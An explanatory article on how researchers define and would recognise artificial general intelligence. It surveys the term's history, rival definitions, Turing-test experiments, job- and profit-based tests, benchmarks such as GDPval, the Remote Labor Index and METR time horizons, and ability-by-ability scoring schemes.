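# How researchers would recognise artificial general intelligence: tests, benchmarks and the idea of a "move 37" moment

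## What researchers are looking for, and what a test of it must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build it, but researchers disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be and how well it must perform. They also have no common test for AGI, so it is unclear how anyone would know if someone had built it.

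In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk took this to show that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to do so with 20 hours of practice.

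### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, made the first known use of the term AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. He defined AGI as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in almost "any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Later writers often quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", as Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) does. With those words included, his standard is whether a machine can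 take a person's place in an organisation.

Few people noticed the paper, and around 2001 or 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, arrived at the same three words independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends to ask for a better one. "Strong AI" was already in use, but philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built existing systems. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

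The book defined AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones it didn't know about when it was created. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, objects that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg explained the looseness by saying that he had meant to name a field of study, the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things. People online then began using the term for a thing and asking when it would arrive. A vague name is adequate for a field because nobody has to decide when a field has been achieved.

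### Definitions that require different things

Legg defines *minimal AGI* as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks that most people can do. He argues that a lower standard could admit systems that fail at things we expect of nearly anyone, while a higher one would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

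*Full AGI*, in Legg's scheme, covers everything human cognition can do, including the work of the rare people who invent physical theories or compose great symphonies. He separates it from minimal AGI because building a machine that matches ordinary people doesn't prove that its builders know how to reach those extraordinary feats. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. Two people whose forecasts for "AGI" differ by five years may therefore expect the same events but use the term for different levels of ability.

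OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than minimal AGI because the system must outperform people with little supervision, but looser because "most" allows for things it cannot do at all. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick compares AI with experts instead of typical adults, but only on most of the intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer.

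François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and rejects the focus on what it can already do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, makes the related complaint about current models that a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better despite having read far less than a person.

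Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, AGI arrived with language models, and all progress since has been a rise in level. The view is coherent, but it makes "AGI" a poor guide to whether a system could do anybody's job.

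Most of these definitions use people as the yardstick, but Legg once tried to do without them. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*). They also gave the idea a mathematical form, which roughly scores an agent in every environment that a computer program could generate and adds up the scores, giving simpler environments more weight. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

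Nobody can compute that length in general, so the measure can't serve as a practical test. Legg described another problem to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and the theory doesn't single out one machine. Using a different machine changes the weights, which can change how two agents rank. Researchers therefore need grounds outside the mathematics for deciding which environments matter. Legg came to think that human intelligence in a human environment was the natural choice, because we know that it exists, that it is powerful, and that matching it would transform the economy. Goertzel argues similarly, but without the formalism, that no real intelligence is totally general, so anyone who uses the word "general" must decide which tasks count.

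### One imagined system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that works through a computer. It writes software, keeps accounts, drafts contracts and deals with customers, all better than the people who now do these jobs and with almost no supervision. Suppose also that jobs like these make up more than half of all economically valuable work. The system has two gaps. It retains nothing from one day to the next, so the company hands it a fresh set of notes every morning. And when it sees a photograph of two cars at different distances, it often cannot tell which car is bigger. (Legg named both weaknesses, continual learning and visual reasoning, in the systems of 2025.)

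This system is AGI under OpenAI's charter. It isn't minimal AGI, because it can't compare two cars or remember yesterday, which nearly anyone can do, and so it isn't full AGI either. Chollet would judge it by how much data and practice it needed to acquire its skills, and it would probably do badly because it forgets what it has learned by the next day. Agüera y Arcas would have counted it as AGI even before it learned bookkeeping.

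They could all agree on every fact about the system, and no further experiment would resolve their disagreement. The verdicts can also be reversed. A machine exactly as good as an average adult at everything would be minimal AGI but would miss OpenAI's standard, because it would outperform only below-average people.

### The concept, the procedure, the evidence and the announcement

People who argue about whether AGI has arrived may be arguing about any of four things. The *concept* is the idea itself, for instance an agent that can do what people can typically do. An *operational definition* states which procedure and result would count as meeting the concept. Legg's is to give the system thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and fail it if it falls short on any of them. If it passes, a team gets months to look for an ordinary cognitive task it cannot do. The *evidence*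 is the result of carrying out the procedure. A *public declaration* is a person saying that the standard has been met, and someone can make one without any of the other three. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the executives who announced AGI's arrival in September 2026 specified no definition, test or threshold.

Turning a concept of AGI into a test is difficult. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and classifying them as narrow or general. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that they did not say which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Two laboratories using the scheme could therefore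 give the same model different grades.

### What can go wrong with a test

A *necessary condition* for AGI is one that every AGI must meet, so a system that fails it is not an AGI. Meeting a *sufficient condition* is enough to show that a system is one. Each task in Legg's collection is a necessary condition, but passing them all is not sufficient, which is why he adds the months of searching. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, treats mastery of language as sufficient. He suggests it is "AGI-complete", meaning that it gives a system the means to a much broader capacity. Musser notes that people don't work this way, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave their mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas's argument therefore depends on language models working differently from people internally.

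A test gives a *false positive* when a system passes without having the ability, and a *false negative* when a system that has the ability fails. One proposed test, which Legg discussed with his interviewer on the Google DeepMind podcast, is to turn a modest sum into a million dollars. This test could produce both errors. A trading program might pass it and be useless at everything else, and many people could not pass it even though they have general intelligence.

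*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A person who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client and notice when a question makes no sense, because in people these abilities tend to occur together. The exam tests a few of them, and we infer the rest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with the same score won't necessarily be able to do what the person could, and that it may be repeating material from its training data. This is probably the most serious weakness of exam scores as evidence of AGI, since a test built for people relies on a correlation between abilities that nobody has established for machines.

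A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the early ARC-AGI benchmarks, for example, each task shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. Solutions to public tasks can end up in the training data, so Burnell and colleagues want test sets that developers never see and an independent party to check both the tasks and the results.

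Benchmarks are also subject to *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A much better mathematician could score at most 2.4 points higher. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. This gap is an example of an *uneven ability profile*, often called jaggedness, in which a system is very strong at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy or routine. The average of the two scores, 69.5%, is a poor description of both the model's mathematics and its office work.

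A model's score may also depend on the *harness*, the software that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a later version in which the system must explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. They concede that this makes a model "more intelligent" whenever somebody improves the software around it, which is awkward.

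Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that might avoid these problems. Some propose a single accomplishment, such as holding a conversation, earning a degree or doing a job. Others compare a system with people one ability at a time, so that strength in one area cannot hide weakness in another. Chollet and those who share his view put the system in an unfamiliar situation and observe how efficiently it learns. Legg would have people look for ordinary tasks that the system still fails. Some researchers hope for one decisive feat, as unmistakable as move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

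## Tests that name one accomplishment: a conversation, a degree, a job

The simplest proposals for recognising AGI name one accomplishment and treat it as a sufficient condition. Anyone who proposes such a test assumes that no system could pass it without also being able to do a great deal else. Researchers have been wrong about this before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *What is AGI?* (2013), a survey of such tests by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that they then added a caution: chess might have a trick to it, a method as unlike human thinking as a wheel is unlike a leg and just as effective. The caution proved justified when chess programs that could do nothing else overtook the best human players in the late 1990s.

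### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers usually run today, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

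Players in the game communicate by typing, so the interrogator can't judge them by voice or appearance. A witness may boast of being strong or beautiful, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration. Turing wanted the questions to cover almost any field of human endeavour. His own examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess position and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. The witness takes half a minute to answer the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred.

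Turing set no pass mark, though people sometimes treat one of his forecasts as one. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also regarded playing the game well as sufficient but not necessary to show that a machine thinks. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a thinking machine might fail to pass for a man for reasons just as irrelevant to whether it thinks. Turing called this a very strong objection, but thought it could be set aside if some machine did play well.

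### A machine that people took for the human

Seventy-five years later, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that machines had passed. Their journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), gave the full design and added a longer version of the experiment.

Most of the recent experiments had used a two-party game, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen went back to Turing's three-party game because it is harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The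 interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human.

The researchers tested two main candidates, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and compared them with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They gave some of the language models only a short prompt explaining that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, with a few useful facts about the setting. They gave the others an added persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

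| System | Persona | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators can't tell the difference, the machine should win about half its games, but it would also win half if they were choosing at random. They rejected ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were paying attention. With the persona, LLaMa was about as convincing as the people it played against, and GPT-4.5 was more convincing. In the longer version, Jones and Bergen had 205 people talk for fifteen minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

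### Why few researchers took this for AGI

The transcripts show that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly justified their verdicts by the witness's writing style or by how smoothly the conversation went. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something any AI would know, so a machine could lose by knowing more. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is best understood as a measure of humanlikeness. This also explains how a machine can beat a real person, since it only has to fit the interrogator's idea of a person better than the real person does.

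The persona is another reason for doubt, because GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with it and 36% with the short prompt. The researchers who wrote the persona therefore supplied much of the insight into what seems human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. He and Jones nevertheless count the result as a pass. They argue that every such system needs some instructions, and that avoiding giveaways isn't enough to win when the other witness is a real person. This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't make a pass better evidence of intelligence.

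Other critics blame the judges. In October 2025 researchers met at the Royal Society in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, and Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that they largely agreed to retire the test. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. Alan Kay, another computer scientist, recalled that ELIZA's inventor was shocked when ordinary people became deluded about the program after very short exposure. The 2025 experiment only partly supports this view, since interrogators who could compare ELIZA with a person usually identified the person correctly. Some who mistook ELIZA for the person thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

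Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, went further at the same meeting, saying that passing Turing's test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. A few minutes of text conversation does not test whether a machine can remember things from one week to the next, learn a new skill or interpret a photograph. A model could therefore pass and still fall well short of minimal AGI.

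Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four San Diego academics, none of them involved in the San Diego experiment, argued that AGI is already here. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) agrees with Turing that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. But the interrogators in the experiment were deciding whether a witness was human, and by 2025 they had reason to think that this was a different question from whether it was intelligent.

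### Coffee, a degree and a job

Later tests replaced conversation with some other accomplishment. The Lovelace test, for instance, requires a creative work that the machine's designers can't explain. In 2013, MIRI listed three more practical tests in order of increasing apparent difficulty, and ranked all of them as harder than the Turing test.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into the *coffee test*. The robot must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", which includes identifying the machine, working out what its buttons do and finding the coffee in a cupboard. The test covers the physical competence that Turing deliberately left out, along with some common sense about kitchens. It omits nearly everything else, including language, mathematics,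 planning more than ten minutes ahead and learning a new subject. A company could also train a robot in thousands of kitchens until no kitchen was really unfamiliar. MIRI gives a similar example from driving. A researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google made its early cars work partly by mapping almost every road precisely beforehand.

In the *robot college student test*, also Goertzel's, the robot must join a university, attend its courses "in the same way as humans" and earn a degree. This is a better test, because the robot has to learn many subjects over several years from teachers who didn't design it. But it doesn't test what a university takes for granted. Lecturers choose the problems, supply the material and announce the date of the exam, so a graduate may never have had to decide what was worth working on. Universities also don't examine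 students on abilities they all share, so a degree has the same weakness as the bar exam when the candidate is a machine. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human tests in general have this problem. A language model that has already read the textbooks could also pass the exams without learning anything from the classes. The phrase "in the same way as humans" is meant to exclude this, but an examiner would struggle to enforce it.

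Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the *employment test*, which first required that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He later relaxed it because many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons. The relaxed version requires only that we *could* automate the economically important jobs completely, whether or not anyone does so. His examples in a lecture included receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a system confined to a screen would fail.

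MIRI favoured this test and suggested how to run it. Someone would list important jobs, write a vocational exam for each, and give the machine every exam. A general intelligence with perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train itself for each one, even though no single person could pass them all. The exams would bring back the problem Davis describes.

The employment test covers far more than the other two, but it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. It also doesn't check whether the abilities are connected in one system. Nilsson wrote of "programs", in the plural, and a thousand narrow programs could fill a thousand jobs without any of them being able to learn a related job. MIRI describes a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow systems, and denies that it would have general intelligence. To be a test of AGI, the employment test must require the same system to do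 all the jobs.

### Earning money and working remotely

Work has become the most popular criterion, at least among companies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profits.

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn this into $1 million within a few months by selling products online, with very little human help. The system would have to find out what people want, have it manufactured, negotiate prices and market it. Suleyman offered this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expected to come before AGI.

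Suleyman's test has the advantage that the system must deal with suppliers who want high prices and customers who want low ones, none of whom are cooperating with the examiner. The result is a bank balance, so nobody has to grade it. The test also excludes programs that can only trade shares, because the money must come from retail. But one run is weak evidence, because a single lucky product could make all the money. Repeated runs would interfere with each other if many copies of the system entered the same market.

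*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, January 2026) proposed the *Turing-AGI test*, which the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng wanted an ordinary competent worker to be able to pass. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, giving feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

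Ng lets the judge try anything, which he thinks was the best part of Turing's game. Developers tend to tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly, but they can't tune them to tasks the judge hasn't invented yet. He drops the deception, noting that in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, simulated typing errors helped programs fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did. He also says he would be glad to see every system fail, because this would deflate claims about AGI that he thinks mislead students and executives.

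Ng's proposal includes learning on the job, which most benchmarks omit, but it isn't yet an operational definition. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. His test samples these tasks through one judge at a time, and he doesn't say how many judges or kinds of work would be enough. A system that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a paralegal. The test also lasts only a few days, which is short compared with most jobs.

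### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks of October 2025 come closer to Nilsson's idea because their authors collected real work from many occupations.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a project at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations in each sector with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

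Patwardhan and colleagues scored models on 220 of the tasks by showing a model's work and a human expert's, unlabelled, to other experts in the same occupation and asking which was better. A score of 50% would mean rough parity with experts on these tasks. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

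For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers instead of commissioning tasks. They collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours and some cost more than $10,000. The AI system gets the client's brief and the input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. At launch, the best system's *automation rate*, the share of projects that met this standard, was 2.5%, or about six projects.

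The two results appeared in the same month, but one suggests near-parity with experts and the other almost no ability to replace anyone. The choice of work probably explains most of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues describe the GDPval tasks as things many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, whereas much freelance work is visual or involves sound. Their own projects were also longer. A headline about the percentage of work AI can do is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the work. Both figures are a year old and describe models their developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence about the benchmarks than about the systems of late 2026.

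The two teams also left out some of the same things. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task in the prompt and give the model one attempt. They concede that in real life it often takes effort to find out what the task is, and they found that models did worse with less context. They exclude work that depends on communication between people or on a lot of tacit knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues exclude projects that involve dealing with a client, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions make scoring possible, but they also remove much of what distinguishes a job from a set of separate tasks.

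### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times and scores them. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. This didn't produce a usable time for 29% of the tasks, so an expert supplied one instead. The model then attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt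 as a success or a failure.

METR fits a curve to these results. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the original version of the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α reflects how capable the model is and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter. With β at 0.7, for example, it is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

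People easily misread this number, which measures how long tasks take humans. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out that it isn't the time a model can work unattended, and the model may need far less time than a person. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The suite also favours a certain kind of work, because a program must be able to score every task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says reinforcement learning does best on this kind of work.

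The latest measurement is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has fewer and fewer of these for the best models. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving models above 16 hours out of the trend line.

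Sixteen hours is two working days, so using the horizon as evidence about whole jobs means extrapolating a long way. If a model's horizon is exactly 16 hours, METR's curve, with β at 0.7, has it completing about 67% of 8-hour tasks and 9% of tasks that take a working month (167 hours). The half-life curve, named in the title of the 2025 article, assumes instead that the risk of failing is the same in every hour of the task. It gives 71% at 8 hours but less than 0.1% at a month. Measurements up to 16 hours could hardly distinguish the two curves, although they differ by a factor of more than a hundred on the month-long task.

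### A job that lasts six months

Suppose a building firm wants to use a model as its bookkeeper for six months, or about 125 working days. The firm first tests the model on single days of work from its old records. Each test includes every instruction the model needs, and an experienced bookkeeper accepts 99% of the results.

At this rate the model will probably make at least one mistake during the job, because the chance of 125 days without one is 0.99 to the power 125, or about 28%. Human bookkeepers make mistakes too, but they find most of them when they next check the books against the bank statement. If the model catches nine in ten of its mistakes before anyone relies on the figures, the chance that none remains is about 88%. If it catches none, the chance stays at 28%, and after a mistake every later report starts from a wrong balance. The firm's test doesn't distinguish between these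 two models, because each test day started with correct books and ended before an old mistake could do any harm.

Some mistakes also aren't random, so a model can do almost every task well and still fail at the job. Suppose the owner mentions on a call in the second week that the firm should split one timber supplier's invoices between two building sites. A benchmark would include this instruction in the prompt every time, but in the job nobody repeats it. By the ninth week the model is working from notes that don't mention it, and it charges all the timber to one site. A reviewer who saw only that day's notes and entries would accept the entries because they agree with the notes. By the sixth month the firm believes that one site is losing money and the other is doing well, and it has priced its next contract on that basis.

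Better notes might have prevented this, but someone would have had to realise in week two that a passing remark would matter in week nine. Making that kind of judgement is a large part of why the firm needed a bookkeeper.

The direct test is to let a model do the whole job alongside a person. Each attempt would take six months, and the model might not be available for that long. When Jones and Bergen wanted to repeat their five-minute experiment with longer conversations, they had to use GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already retired.

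## Scoring a system ability by ability against people

The building firm's imaginary bookkeeper did each day's work well but failed at the job because it remembered so little from week to week. A separate memory test would have shown the problem much sooner. Several groups of researchers want to use tests of this kind to recognise AGI. They list the abilities that make up human cognition, test a system on each one, and compare its results with people's. This produces a profile with a score for each ability, instead of a single pass or fail.

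### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's six levels were an early step in this direction. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI. All of them required some generality, but a few set no standard for how well a system must perform, so the paper grades performance and generality separately. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

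| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none |
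| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess machine Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT in 2023 could write a short essay as well as a competent adult, but it was worse at mathematics and often got facts wrong, so Morris and colleagues put it at level 1. They require *metacognitive* skills, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. The system also doesn't have to be in use, because law or public opinion might prevent people from deploying a capable system.

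The scheme turns some disagreements about how to define AGI into disagreements about levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already AGI at the Emerging AGI level. They match Legg's definition with Competent AGI and the definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI.

Competent AGI may be further from Legg's minimal AGI than this suggests, because the comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. For writing in Portuguese, it would be people fluent in Portuguese, and for drafting contracts it would presumably be lawyers. Most people have never learned most skills, so a typical adult would fall below the median skilled adult on many tasks. How much this matters depends on which tasks are included, which Morris and colleagues left open. They wanted a "living benchmark"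 to which testers keep adding tasks, and they expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of them, but probably not all.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme has six levels of performance but only two of generality. If "most tasks" means more than half, a system that matches skilled adults on 55% of tasks gets the same label as one that matches them on 95%. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead grade generality by the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

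This seems right up to a point, but the result depends on how someone counts tasks. If translating between each pair of 20 languages is a separate task, a program that only translates has mastered 190 tasks. Counting abilities avoids this problem, provided there is a principled way to decide what the abilities are.

### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from psychology. Psychologists have long given large groups of people many tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits tend to be good at repeating sentences, both tests probably draw on the same ability. Psychologists find such groups of tests with a statistical method called factor analysis.

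The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* (CHC) combines the results of about a century of this work and arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a story or scanning a page for a word. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as long-term memory and processing speed, and the top layer is the general factor *g*. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

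Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence and gave each of them 10% of the total score. They define a system that scores 100% as AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | spelling, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
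| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving new problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
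| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each broad ability's 10% is divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4%, deduction and theory of mind 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation.

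To test memory storage, an examiner might ask the system the name of someone it met yesterday, or check whether it still applies a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on this and on avoiding invented facts, which is worth 4% within memory retrieval.

Developers can work around these weaknesses. They can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a long record of earlier work into the text the model reads before answering, and they can attach a search engine so that the model invents fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. The long record takes a lot of computation to process, and it becomes unworkable when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

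The definition describes the tasks, gives examples, and leaves examiners to use the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't pass by training on a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise examiners to rephrase questions in case a model has seen them. But two examiners may give the same system different scores, and nobody is responsible for keeping the scores up to date. The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, presents the same two totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't appear to have scored a later model. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, so it shouldn't be quoted as the score of AI in late 2026.

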